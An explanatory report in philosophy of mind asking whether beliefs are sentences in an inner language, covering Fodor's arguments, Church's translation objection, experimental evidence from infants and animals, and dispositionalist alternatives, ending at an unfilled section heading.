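# Are mental states sentences in an inner language, and is having such a sentence already a relation of meaning?

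## What it means to call a belief a sentence in the head

Sententialism is the view that to believe, want or fear something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence of an inner language. This language, also called the language of thought or Mentalese, is a system of symbols inside the thinker, with a grammar and meanings. Sententialists hold that thinking takes place in it. Versions of the idea go back to Augustine, and William of Ockham gave it its first systematic treatment in his *Summa Logicae*, around 1323. After a long neglect, it returned in the 1970s, above all with Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued that the best psychology of the day posited such a language, and that this was good reason to think there is one.

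### Attitudes and their contents

Ada believes that whales are mammals. Her belief is a propositional attitude: a mental state, such as believing, hoping or fearing, that people report with a that-clause or something close to one. Its content is what it represents to be so, here that whales are mammals. That content makes it a belief about whales, and the belief is true if and only if whales are mammals.

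A wish can have the same content as a belief. Philosophers often distinguish the two by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls it. A belief has to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If whales turned out to be fish, Ada's belief would be false, but a wish with the same content would only be unsatisfied.

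Frege, and Russell for part of his career, took believing to be a relation between a thinker and a proposition. A proposition in this sense is an abstract entity that has its truth condition essentially. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" express the same proposition, and although either sentence might have meant something else if its language had developed differently, the proposition could not have had a different truth condition. It is hard to explain how a mind can grasp an abstract entity, and by 1918, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell had decided that there were no propositions. Sententialists offer a more tangible object of belief, an inner sentence that has content and can also cause things to happen in the head. They can still accept propositions, as Fodor does when he treats them as what inner sentences express, though Hartry Field declines to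 posit them.

### The belief box

A symbol has a form as well as a meaning. The form of the written word "whale" is five letters in a certain order, which somebody who knows no English can copy correctly. Its meaning makes it a word for whales. The distinction matters because a machine can work on form alone. Given any sentence of the shape "P and Q", it can write down P, and will never go from a truth to a falsehood by doing so, even if nothing in the machine represents what P is about. Fodor thought that mental computation works this way. Other philosophers agree that there are inner symbols but think their meaning also affects how the computation runs.

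Sentence types also differ from sentence tokens. "Whales are mammals" is one type no matter how many copies a printer makes, and each copy is a token. An inner sentence is likewise a repeatable type, and sententialists generally assume that its tokens are states or events in the nervous system.

According to sententialism, Ada believes that whales are mammals because a token of an inner sentence with that meaning is in her belief box. The phrase "belief box" goes back to Stephen Schiffer and is shorthand for a functional role, not a compartment of the brain. A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states. Ada's sentence has the role of a belief if, for instance, it combines with an inner sentence meaning that Moby Dick is a whale to produce another, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. It should also work together with her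 desires to guide her actions, such as which shelf she goes to when she wants a book on whales. The same sentence in another role would be a wish. She would not use it as a premise in reasoning, and it would dispose her to be pleased at the news that whales are mammals. Sententialists leave the exact description of these roles to scientific psychology.

Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, takes talk of sentences in the head literally to find out what the theory requires. He imagines a tiny screen inside someone's skull, covered with English sentences. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take those sentences for the owner's beliefs. Matching the owner's beliefs would not be enough either, even if a sentence about an elephant appeared when an elephant came into view and disappeared when the elephant left. If a surgeon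 could remove the screen without changing the owner's thought or behaviour, the sentences would be only a by-product of the beliefs. Stich would be convinced if the sentences affected what happened next, for example if a device scanned the premises and added a conclusion, and the conclusion failed to appear when someone covered one of the premises.

Nothing in a brain looks like writing, but Stich points out that a cassette tape also carries sentences that no one could find by looking at it. He supposes that a code in the brain would have to match words with types of neurochemical state, and word order with relations among those states. He doubts that anyone can say in full generality when a brain state counts as encoding a given sentence. This doubt is serious for sententialists, who need Ada's brain state to be a token of one sentence rather than another. But the theory is still intelligible,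 which is all the imaginary screen was meant to show.

### What makes it a language

Calling the inner symbols a language is a claim about their structure. A language has parts that recur in different sentences. The word "whale", for example, is the same word in "Whales are mammals" and in "Moby Dick is a whale". A language also has a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols are units. In "Ada is asleep and whales are mammals", the words "whales are mammals" form a unit that means something by itself, but "asleep and whales" does not. Finally, a language has what philosophers call compositionality, which means that the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "Mammals are whales" has the same words as "Whales are mammals" in a different order, and it is false.

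Fodor adds the condition that when Ada has a complex sentence in her belief box, she also has its parts there, as literal parts of the same mental event. Frege and Russell could already say that the *proposition* Ada believes has components, but Fodor makes the stronger, psychological claim that her *believing* it has them. Maps and pictures also have parts whose arrangement matters, but few people would call a map a sentence, so many sententialists go further and expect the inner language to contain counterparts of "not", "if" and "all".

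The inner language need not be English. Mentalese presumably has no sounds, and it may lack much else that spoken languages have. Stich remarks that nobody expects to find English sentences in the head of someone who speaks only Korean, or in the family dog, but people credit both with beliefs. Gilbert Harman proposed that thinkers use the language they speak. Fodor instead proposed an innate code common to the species. On his view, Ada and a Korean zoologist who agrees with her have tokens of the same inner sentence, although they would express their belief in different words.

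### Beliefs and reports of belief

In this report, "sententialism" is a claim about mental states, such as Ada's belief that whales are mammals. A separate claim is that the English sentence "Ada believes that whales are mammals" refers to a sentence. Leeds (1979), in *Church's Translation Argument*, calls this second claim the linguistic theory and explains it by treating the word "that" as a hidden pair of quotation marks. Other writers call the linguistic theory "sententialism" as well.

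The linguistic theory is attractive because it would explain how Ada may believe that Moby Dick is a whale without believing that the animal that took Ahab's leg is a whale, even though Moby Dick is that animal. If belief reports quote sentences, the two reports quote different sentences, and one can be true without the other, just as someone can write "Moby Dick is a whale" on a blackboard without writing the longer sentence. Stich uses the same comparison to show how well quotation would explain the logic of belief reports.

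Stalnaker (1990) argues in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* that an ordinary belief report makes no claim about the structure of what the believer has stored, and that this would hold even if psychologists one day found that people do store information in sentences. In his example, Angus says that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, and he plans his journeys accordingly. Suppose Angus keeps this information as a mental map, which he consults when he needs it. Nobody would conclude that he lacks the belief.

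The best-known objection to the linguistic theory comes from the logician Alonzo Church, who directed it in 1950 at Rudolf Carnap. Church's example was Columbus's belief that the world is round, and he translated into German; Ada and French will do as well. If the linguistic theory is right, these two sentences have the same meaning:

- Ada believes that whales are mammals.
- Ada believes "Whales are mammals".

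Now translate both. The quoted words must stay in English, because the sentence that contains them is about those very words:

- Ada croit que les baleines sont des mammifères.
- Ada croit « Whales are mammals ».

A French speaker who knows no English learns what Ada believes from "Ada croit que les baleines sont des mammifères." If the French version quotes the English sentence instead, the reader learns only that Ada has something to do with a string of foreign words. The two French sentences therefore differ in meaning. Good translation preserves meaning, so the English sentences they translate must differ too, and the one with the quotation cannot be an analysis of the plain report.

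Church's main point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, was that the quotational version omits a fact needed to get from Ada's relation to the words "whales are mammals" to what she believes. The missing fact is that these words mean in English that whales are mammals, which is an accident of history. Church did not think the argument depended on translation. Carnap replied that by "English" he meant a language with particular rules of meaning, which would include the missing fact. Church conceded that this weakened the objection. But a German who adopted Carnap's proposal would analyse the belief using a German sentence, and Church seems to have assumed that a correct analysis should not vary with the language of the person giving it.

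Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, defends the linguistic theory by attacking the inference from what a sentence conveys to what it refers to. She disputes nothing about translation. Suppose two competent English speakers hear the English sentence 'Pierre said, "La neve è bianca"', and one of them also knows Italian. Only the bilingual hearer learns what Pierre said about snow, although the sentence refers to the same things for both. Quotation marks display words, and people who know the words cannot help understanding them. According to Felappi, the same happens with belief reports. "Ada believes that whales are mammals" refers to an English sentence, which English speakers automatically understand. The French report refers to a French sentence, which French speakers understand in the same way. If the French report kept the English words, it would still refer to the English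 sentence, but French speakers who don't know English would not learn what Ada believes. On this account, the linguistic theory would lead us to expect the contrast that Church noticed.

This is a good answer to the translation argument, but it has an awkward consequence. On Felappi's version, anyone who knows that Ada believes a certain English sentence knows that Ada believes that whales are mammals. In Schiffer's example, Zoltan speaks only Hungarian, and someone tells him that Ada believes the English sentence "Whales are mammals". By the linguistic theory he now knows that Ada believes that whales are mammals, yet he has no idea what she believes. Felappi accepts the result. She calls the case exotic and argues that defenders of propositions have similar trouble with Mary, who hears a physicist lecture on the Higgs boson, understands next to nothing, and still knows in some sense what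 the physicist thinks. Not everyone will find the two cases equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* agrees with Church that "believes that" resists any reading on which it relates people to sentences. There are other worries besides translation. Seymour (1992), in *A Sentential Theory*, lists the charges that treating belief as a predicate of sentences lets logical paradoxes back in and that it requires too strict a standard of synonymy.

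Sententialism is compatible with either outcome of this dispute. If Church is right that the words "that whales are mammals" name a proposition, Fodor can agree and add that Ada is related to that proposition through an inner sentence that expresses it. Church's test is a test of sameness of meaning, but sententialism, as Stich stresses, is a hypothesis about what beliefs are, not an account of what the word "believes" means. Similarly, a chemist's account of water describes what water is, not what a child means by "water".

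Suppose instead that Felappi is right. Leeds observes that a person can stand in the relation that the report describes without speaking any language. He compares this to temperature. Saying that the air is at 50 degrees relates it to the number 50, but no one looks for the number in the air. An English sentence could likewise specify Ada's state without being in her head. James Higginbotham, for example, took believing a sentence to be having a belief with the same content as the sentence, which leaves open what that belief consists in.

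The dispute affects one piece of evidence for inner sentences. If belief reports quoted the sentences in people's heads, inner sentences would explain the odd logic of those reports with almost no further assumptions. Stich notes that this explanation no longer works if the inner language isn't English, because sententialists then have to explain how the English sentence in the report matches the believer's inner one. Sententialists therefore need better evidence than the grammar of "believes that".

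### Internalising an expression

Whatever the inner language is, a thinker has to have its expressions in order to think with them. Philosophers use several names for this relation, none of them standard. This report uses "internalisation" for the relation between a thinker and any expression that the thinker has internally and thinks with. Stalnaker mentions theories that explain thought as an "internalization of speech", but internalisation in the sense used here need not start from speech, since the expression could be an innate symbol.

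"Internalise" has two senses that are easily confused. On the storage reading, to internalise a sentence is to have it in the belief box or in a similar role. Ada has internalised an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals, because she believes it. On the vocabulary reading, to internalise an expression is to have it as part of the language one thinks in, regardless of which sentences containing it one believes. Ada's brother Ben is sure that whales are fish. He has not stored Ada's sentence as a belief, but he can deny it, wonder about it and reason from it for the sake of argument, so he has internalised its words as fully as she has.

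A semantic relation consists at least partly in facts about meaning, reference or truth. The relation between the word "whale" and whales is semantic. The relation between a book and the shelf that holds it is not, even though the book is full of meaningful sentences. An intentional relation consists in a mental state being about something, as Ada's belief is about whales.

This raises two questions. The first is whether believing, wanting and other such states really consist in having sentences of an inner language in the right roles. The second is whether internalising an expression is a plain causal or computational fact, like a book's being on a shelf, or already a semantic or intentional relation. Field's formula for belief suggests that it is a plain causal or computational fact, because the formula treats having an inner sentence and that sentence's meaning as separate ingredients.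 This seems natural enough for storing a sentence, since a role in a belief box is a matter of causes and effects. It is less obvious for having a word, because saying that Ben has a word for whales in the language he thinks in sounds very much like saying that he understands it.

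## The case for an inner language

Fodor argued that an inner language best explains certain facts about thinking that hardly anyone disputes. He did not rely on the grammar of "believes that", which provides little support for sententialism. His main arguments are in *The Language of Thought* and in the appendix to *Psychosemantics* (1987). They are inferences to the best explanation, so they lose force if someone can explain the same facts equally well without inner sentences.

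### Unlimited thoughts from finite means

Few people have ever wondered how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations each year. The example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and readers understand it at once, although the thought is new to them. Fodor's argument from such cases, which philosophers call the argument from productivity, goes like this:

1. There is no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person can think.
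2. A person has only a finite stock of concepts.
3. A finite stock can yield unlimited representations only through rules that combine parts and can apply again to their own results.
4. So people think with representations that have recurring parts and a grammar, as sentences do.

The rules have to be repeatable. Someone who can think that Jo went to the shop and then to the park can add that Jo then went back to the shop, and so on. Nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts, because people have limited attention, memory and time. Fodor defends the claim by distinguishing what a mechanism could do with unlimited time and memory (competence) from what it actually does (performance). For example, a child who knows long multiplication has a method that works even for numbers too long to write down in a lifetime.

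Critics reply that this is evidence for a very large capacity, not an unlimited one. But even a very large capacity is hard to explain unless thoughts have parts. A thousand names and a thousand verbs like "call" or "admire" can be combined into a billion thoughts of the form "Louise called Abdel", and nobody could have acquired those one at a time. This weaker argument avoids the controversial first premise, but it gives no reason to think that the rules apply to their own results, which is one of their more language-like features.

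### Systematicity

Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this the basis of a second argument in 1988, mainly as a weapon against neural networks, a use that belongs to a later section. It needs no claim about infinity:

1. A person who can think that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can usually also think that *b* stands in that relation to *a*.
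2. If the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, this is just what one would expect. If they have no parts, it is a coincidence, and one that recurs for almost every relation.
3. So thoughts have parts that can change places.

Fodor compared a thinker without structured thoughts to a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist may know how to say that the hotel is behind the station but not how to say that the station is behind the hotel. Native speakers do not have gaps like this, and people do not seem to have them in their thinking either.

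The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from introspection and from what people can say and understand. Neither is available for babies or baboons, so Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a version about learning, in which a creature that can learn that *a* stands in a relation to *b* can also learn that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. A more serious limitation is that the conclusion is about parts and their arrangement, and the parts need not be words. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged, and someone who can draw a map with the church north of the pub can also draw one with the pub north of the church.

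### Reasoning that follows form

Suppose Ada thinks that there is no coffee at home. She also thinks that if there is no coffee at home, she should stop at the shop after work. These two thoughts lead her to a third, that she should stop at the shop. The third thought is an *effect* of the other two, and it also *follows* from them. Fodor wanted to know how one process can do both:

1. In reasoning, thoughts cause further thoughts, and they often do so in a way that leads from truths to truths.
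2. What a state of Ada's brain causes depends on its physical properties, and coffee is not in her brain.
3. If her thoughts are sentences, their physical properties can carry their grammatical form, and a mechanism that responds only to form can still preserve truth.
4. Nobody has a comparably good explanation that does without sentences.
5. So reasoning probably consists in operations on inner sentences.

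The third premise relies on two achievements from outside psychology. Logicians showed that the validity of a great many inferences depends only on the form of the sentences, and Alan Turing showed how a machine could carry out any step-by-step procedure on symbols. Together these results explain much of how a physical thing could be rational. Ada's brain can work in accordance with a rule without a further inner sentence that states it, just as a calculator adds without reading a description of addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's theory requires an explicit representation of a rule only when the thinker consults it.

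In this argument, sentences play a role that maps and pictures may not be able to play, since it is unclear how a map would express "if". But the argument works best for deductive inference. When Ada sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained, she needs to know that rain is a likelier cause than a street-cleaning lorry, and she can't get that from the form of her premise. Fodor himself argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that computation over form has trouble with this sort of reasoning.

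### Hesperus and Phosphorus

The planet Venus appears in the evening at some times of year and before sunrise at others. The ancient Greeks called it Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, and at first took it for two different bodies. Suppose Ada is in the same position. She has often seen Hesperus and believes that it is bright, but she has only heard of Phosphorus and has no view about its brightness. Sententialists argue:

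1. Ada believes that Hesperus is bright and does not believe that Phosphorus is bright.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus, so if belief were just a relation to a planet and a property, she could not have the first belief without having the second.
3. The difference matters to what she infers and does. She may promise a friend a bright planet this evening and promise nothing for tomorrow morning.
4. Two inner names for one planet would explain all this, because a sentence with one name could be in her belief box while the corresponding sentence with the other name was not.
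5. So her belief is probably a relation to an inner sentence.

This explanation also covers what happens when Ada learns some astronomy and acquires the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus". With that as a premise, she can infer "Phosphorus is bright" from "Hesperus is bright" by a rule that depends only on the sentences' form. Until then, the two names are as separate in her reasoning as "Venus" and "Mars".

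Gottlob Frege, who made the puzzle famous, held that the two names have different senses. Fodor places the difference in the inner symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to treat a concept as an inner word together with what it denotes, so Ada's two concepts of Venus differ even though they denote the same thing. The case shows that there is a difference in Ada's thinking that the planet alone can't explain. It is less clear that this must be a difference between inner words, because Ada could also fail to connect two mental pictures of the sky, and Stalnaker explains the case without inner sentences.

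### Six marks of a language-like format

Maps and pictures have structure too, so an argument that thoughts have structure cannot establish an inner language. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, therefore say relatively little about productivity and systematicity. Defenders of the theory once called it the only game in town. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think it has many rivals and is the best of them, and they look for evidence in experimental psychology. They describe six marks of a language-like format:

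- It has discrete constituents. Deleting "red" from "a red dog" leaves "dog" intact, whereas in a picture of a red dog the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.
- It has role-filler independence, which means that a constituent stays the same whatever role it plays, and a role stays the same whatever fills it. Abdel is the driver in "Abdel drove Louise" and the passenger in "Louise drove Abdel", but the name is the same.
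- It has predicate–argument structure. Applying "fly" to "pigs" gives something that is true or false.
- It has logical operators, such as "not", "or" and "if".
- It has inferential promiscuity, which is their name for being available for inference automatically and without the help of a spoken language.
- It has abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

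No single mark is necessary, but the hypothesis is that they cluster, so a system with one is more likely to have the others. Such clustering would be surprising if there were no language-like format, since evidence for discrete constituents may look nothing like evidence for abstract content. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also accept that minds use images, maps and associations. They claim that many formats in many mental systems are languages of thought, and that a single animal may have several. This is a looser view than Fodor's, in which a whole species shares an innate code.

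### Adults, infants and a parrot

Some of the evidence comes from implicit attitudes, the quick evaluations that people make without deliberating. Psychologists long thought that these were associations, which grow stronger as two things occur together. In experiments by Kurdi and Dunham (2021), described by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, participants read sentences such as "If you see a green circle, you can conclude that Ibbonif is trustworthy", and were also told that a purple pentagon would mean that Ibbonif was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes, and later took a test of implicit attitudes. Ibbonif's name had occurred with one good word and one bad word, so if the attitudes were associations, they should have been neutral. Instead, they depended on which shape the participants had seen. Participants who read only the conditional sentence and saw no shape formed no attitude either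 way. In related work by Kurdi and Banaji, telling participants once which things went together had more effect than showing them 37 pairings.

Association alone cannot easily explain these results, but the participants were adults reading English. In a commentary on the article, Adina Roskies and Colin Allen object that models with language-like parts will naturally fit tasks posed in language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that automatic judgements do not depend on verbal working memory, which inner speech plausibly uses. If they are right, inner speech does not explain the results, but people could still have acquired a language-like format by learning to speak. Subjects who have no language are therefore a better test.

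Many experiments with such subjects test reasoning of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". In the simplest, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, go to the other cup. Mody and Carey (2016) noticed that this choice does not require "or". A child could think "maybe it's here" about each cup separately and drop one of these thoughts on seeing the empty cup. So they used two pairs of cups, hid a reward in each pair, and showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair then certainly has a reward, while each cup in the untouched pair has an even chance. A child who thinks only "maybe it's here" about each cup has no reason to prefer the certain one. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded at this task, but children of two and a half did not.

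Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version of the task, where guessing would have succeeded a third of the time. He did better than five-year-old children, though the result comes from a single bird. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) measured where twelve-month-old infants looked as two objects, such as a snake and a ball, went behind screens and a cup took one away without showing which. When the snake reappeared, the infants could work out that the ball was in the cup, and their looking times showed that they expected it there. At the moment of inference, their pupils widened and their eyes moved quickly towards the hidden object, as adults' do in the same task. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that infants and adults are performing the same computation.

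Susan Carey, one of the inventors of the four-cup task, proposes instead that young children and baboons imagine one possibility at a time and treat it as the truth. This would explain why, when one cup holds a reward and a pair of cups has a reward in only one of them, three-year-olds choose the certain cup only about half the time. In their reply to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute the children's errors to the task's demands on memory. They cite a test with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds chose the machine that had to produce the right gumball over one that only might about 90 per cent of the time. They also cite chimpanzees that pulled the ropes to both of two opaque boxes when either might contain food, but pulled only one rope when the boxes were transparent.

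The chimpanzees apparently had two possibilities in mind at once, which counts against Carey's explanation as a general account. But chimpanzees also put a hand under only one exit when someone drops a reward into a forked tube. A creature could also keep two pictures in mind without having a symbol for "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that the debate about logic in babies and animals is open.

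### Is the hypothesis too easy to satisfy?

Roskies and Allen also object that almost any representation could count as language-like under the new definition. Their example is an old model of visual attention in which the brain has one map for colours, another for shapes, and so on. A spotlight of attention combines whatever features are at the same place. They say one could describe this model as having predicates and reusable parts, though nobody would call it a language.

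Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that such maps have none of the six marks, and they point to evidence that could have counted against their view. Vision scientists posit "object files", temporary records that the visual system uses to track individual objects. People remember or forget whether a book was open independently of whether they remember its colour, and they sometimes attach a remembered feature to the wrong object. If the features in an object file had always been lost together, there would have been no support for discrete constituents. This is a good answer for object files, but it is harder to say what would refute the claim that the six marks cluster. David Pereplyotchik asks whether finding only half of the marks in musical cognition would refute it. A single exception cannot refute a claim about probabilities, and without an expected rate of co-occurrence nobody can tell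 how many exceptions would be too many.

Sam McGrath and colleagues ask why the marks should cluster at all. If having a language of thought just means having the marks, then a neural network with the marks has one, and evidence for the marks is not evidence against neural networks. If the marks are instead symptoms of an underlying mechanism, someone has to say what it is. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that they don't know which is right, but they are working on the assumption that the marks have a deeper cause.

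Much of this evidence is not about belief, which matters for sententialists. An object file might be a sentence in the visual system without being in anyone's belief box. The experiments on implicit attitudes are more relevant to belief, because the representations they study respond to evidence and affect how people evaluate others, roughly as beliefs do.

### What kind of language could a brain use?

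If there are inner sentences, brains have to process them. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, uses this requirement to choose between versions of the theory. The most modest version is only that some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way. A stronger version adds that the brain processes these states by computation. Fodor's classical version adds that the representations and computations are digital, so the brain operates on strings of discrete symbols, much as an ordinary computer operates on 0s and 1s. Piccinini defends a nonclassical version, in which the brain computes over language-like representations but neither the representations nor the computations are digital.

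Sententialists have often said that we learn from neuroscience only how the brain implements computations that psychologists discover by other means. Piccinini objects that a computation needs a suitable architecture, an organised set of components such as a computer's processor and memory. Not every physical system has the architecture for digital symbols, and he thinks enough is known about nervous systems to rule the classical version out. He does not rely on the popular argument that brains work in parallel and computers do not, since the circuits of digital computers also do many things in parallel.

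A defender of Fodor could point out that the voltages in a microchip also vary continuously, and that the chip is digital only because of how its circuits treat them. Graded signals in single neurons would therefore not settle whether the brain's computation is digital. Piccinini needs evidence about how larger neural systems use those signals, which is why he gives architecture so much weight. He also does not offer a detailed model of how a nonclassical language would work.

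If Piccinini is right, Fodor's argument from reasoning is weakened more than his arguments from productivity and systematicity. Productivity and systematicity require recombinable parts, which a nonclassical language could have. But Fodor explained how thinking preserves truth by supposing that its steps respond only to form, and according to Piccinini, neural computations also depend on many other features. Something else would have to explain why people's reasoning is as reliable as it is. Piccinini's version is also narrower in scope, because he thinks the evidence supports it only for human capacities bound up with natural language, which excludes Griffin.

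### Where basic concepts come from

In an experiment that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss, Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) taught people invented words such as "wudsy" by giving examples. A wudsy might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The computer models that best matched the human learners formed hypotheses in an inner language whose basic symbols included the usual logical connectives and quantifiers such as "all". Models that only compared new objects with remembered examples did badly.

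Someone who learns "wudsy" in this way must already be able to think "the tallest object that is either blue or green", which is no problem because the new concept is made up of old ones. But suppose the concept of a whale is basic, meaning that it is not made up of simpler concepts. To learn the word "whale" by testing hypotheses, Ben would have to form the hypothesis that it applies to whales, and he cannot state this in his inner language unless he already has a symbol for whales. So he can learn the English word but not the concept. The same is true of every basic concept. Fodor also thought that very few words can be defined in simpler terms, which would make most concepts basic.

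Fodor accepted the conclusion. On his view, people are born with the resources of the inner language, and experience *triggers* a basic concept instead of teaching it. The triggering experience causes a person to acquire the concept, but need not be evidence for anything. Critics ask how evolution could have given anyone a symbol for carburettors. Fodor could reply that finding this hard to believe is not an argument against it, and that his opponents still have to explain how someone could learn a concept without already having it.

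Several people have tried to provide one. Models like Piantadosi's start with a small set of basic symbols and construct the rest from them. This works for "wudsy" and has had some success with number concepts, but it requires ordinary concepts to have definitions, and good definitions are notoriously hard to find. Carey denies that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. In her best-known example, children first learn to recite "one, two, three" as a list of nearly meaningless words, and later use the order of the list to work out what the words mean. A follower of Fodor will ask how a child could notice that each word stands for one more than the last without already having some way of thinking about numbers.

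In another commentary, Iris Oved and colleagues suggest that when features regularly occur together, a thinker can use a symbol for the combination, or for a hidden essence that explains it. This fits more easily with an inner language. Ben might notice that blowholes, flukes and enormous size go together, suppose that a single kind of animal explains this, and introduce a new symbol for that kind. His hypothesis would be about "whatever explains these features", so he could state it without a whale symbol, and the new symbol need not have parts. He would still need symbols for the features and for explanation, so some symbols would have to be innate or come from elsewhere. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubt that concepts are so closely tied to the features by which people recognise things. They take no side on whether every word-sized concept is unlearned, as Fodor held, but their version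 of the theory allows for the kind of learning Carey describes.

The objection from concept learning therefore applies only to Fodor's account of where the vocabulary comes from, and sententialists can choose a different one. Their choice affects what internalising an expression consists in on the vocabulary reading. If experience merely triggers Ben's whale symbol, acquiring it could be just a causal event. But if he introduces the symbol as a name for whatever kind explains the blowholes and flukes, he seems to settle what it is about when he acquires it.

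## The case for beliefs without stored sentences

Arguments for an inner language start from what happens inside a thinker's head, but some philosophers start instead from what the whole thinker does. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, says "yes" when a friend asks if there is any, and is surprised to find none. These philosophers think that such facts settle whether she has the belief. Her brain may also contain inner sentences, but on their view believing doesn't consist in having them.

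### Identifying a belief by what it does

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that beliefs are dispositions. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he describes believing something as being disposed to act and react in the ways characteristic of people who believe it. His *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* includes dispositions to feel and to think, so his view is not behaviourism. For example, part of believing that there is beer on a shelf is being disposed to feel surprise if the shelf is empty.

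Schwitzgebel favours cases where it seems wrong to say simply that someone does or doesn't believe something. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. According to Schwitzgebel, she is in some respects like someone who believes that he smokes and in other respects not, and once we have described these respects, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it. Sententialists seem to need a definite answer, because on their view a sentence is either in her belief box or not.

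An interpreter can predict what something will do by supposing that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. According to his view, interpretationism, if the method works reliably and nothing simpler would do as well, the thing has the beliefs the interpreter attributed to it. An interpreter can use the method to predict a person, a dog, a chess program or a language model.

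Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis describe beliefs as ways of dividing possibilities. Before Ada looks out of the window, she thinks it might be raining or it might be dry. When she sees the rain, she rules out the dry possibilities. Philosophers call a complete way things might be a possible world. The set of possible worlds Ada has not ruled out can describe her beliefs at any moment, and she believes that it is raining if it is raining in all of them. That belief and her desire to stay dry explain why she takes an umbrella.

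Stalnaker uses information to explain why a state of Ada's brain rules out some possibilities and not others. A state carries the information that the tank is empty if the empty tank causes it and it would not have occurred otherwise. A state *represents* the tank as empty if it would carry that information under normal conditions. A fuel gauge stuck at "empty" therefore misrepresents a full tank. But a gauge has no beliefs, because a belief must also be available to guide what its owner does to get what it wants or needs. Stalnaker states both conditions without mentioning sentences.

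Psychologists might discover inner sentences that play roughly the role of beliefs. Some philosophers would then explain what a belief is about by explaining what its inner sentence means. In *Must Beliefs be Sentences?*, Brian Loar (1983) compares this strategy with a functionalist theory, in which explanation starts with reports of the form "Ada believes that..." and nothing linguistic is more basic. A functionalist can identify Ada's belief by its functional role and use the that-clause only to specify that role, as a number specifies a temperature.

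Fodor replied at the same 1982 meeting. In *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"*, he argues that the contrast matters less than Loar thinks, because the only version of functionalism likely to succeed treats attitudes as relations to mental representations. Gilbert Harman objected in *Beliefs and Concepts* (1982) that concepts, rather than the beliefs that employ them, have roles in thought. If Harman is right, we can't describe the role of Ada's belief about whales without mentioning its parts. Neither reply shows that the parts must be words. Loar's question would remain even if everyone agreed that there were sentences in the head, because he asks whether the meaning of those sentences explains what beliefs are about or the other way round.

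### The program that brings out its queen

Dennett's best-known example against stored sentences comes from a designer of chess programs, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". If the designer's remark was literally true, a system can have a belief without storing a sentence that expresses it.

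Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, examines how such a program might work. He first sets aside an uninteresting possibility, that the program could have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece and apply it in each game by generating the goal "bring out the queen". The program would then store that sentence while running, even though the programmer never wrote it.

Even if a program stores no sentence stating a piece of information, the information could still be in the order in which the program does things. Robert Cummins gives the example of a program that looks for faults in circuits and tests the capacitors only after checking the power supply. Once it is testing capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, though it has no record of this. Similarly, a chess program might consider moving its queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring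 rewards aggressive moves, it will turn to the queen too soon, because such moves are hard to find in the opening.

The information could also depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" can lead a visitor to Cummins's house without specifying its location, and the same directions might lead to the bus depot on different streets. Similarly, a chess program with poor tactics for controlling the centre might bring out its queen only because good opponents force it to.

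Finally, the program might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, bring out the queen". Cummins denies that even this would be a belief. The program *executes* the instruction, as a calculator executes the rules of addition, but does not *represent* it. The program can use its records of the pieces' positions as premises, and it could check them against evidence if it were able to learn. Those records come closer to beliefs than the instruction does, because it can do neither with the instruction.

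Sententialists can therefore reply that the program behaves *as if* it had the belief. People make the same distinction about each other. Fluent English speakers say "a big red bus" and almost never "a red big bus", but many are surprised to hear that adjective order follows a rule. It would be odd to say they had believed the rule all along.

The reply defeats the example but gives little support to sententialism. Cummins denies the program a belief because it can't reason with the instruction or revise it, and these are facts about what the program can do. Schwitzgebel could give the same reason. A program that did reason about early queen moves and gave them up after losing enough games would be a much better candidate for the belief, and Dennett would question whether a stored sentence could add anything.

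### Beliefs nobody has considered

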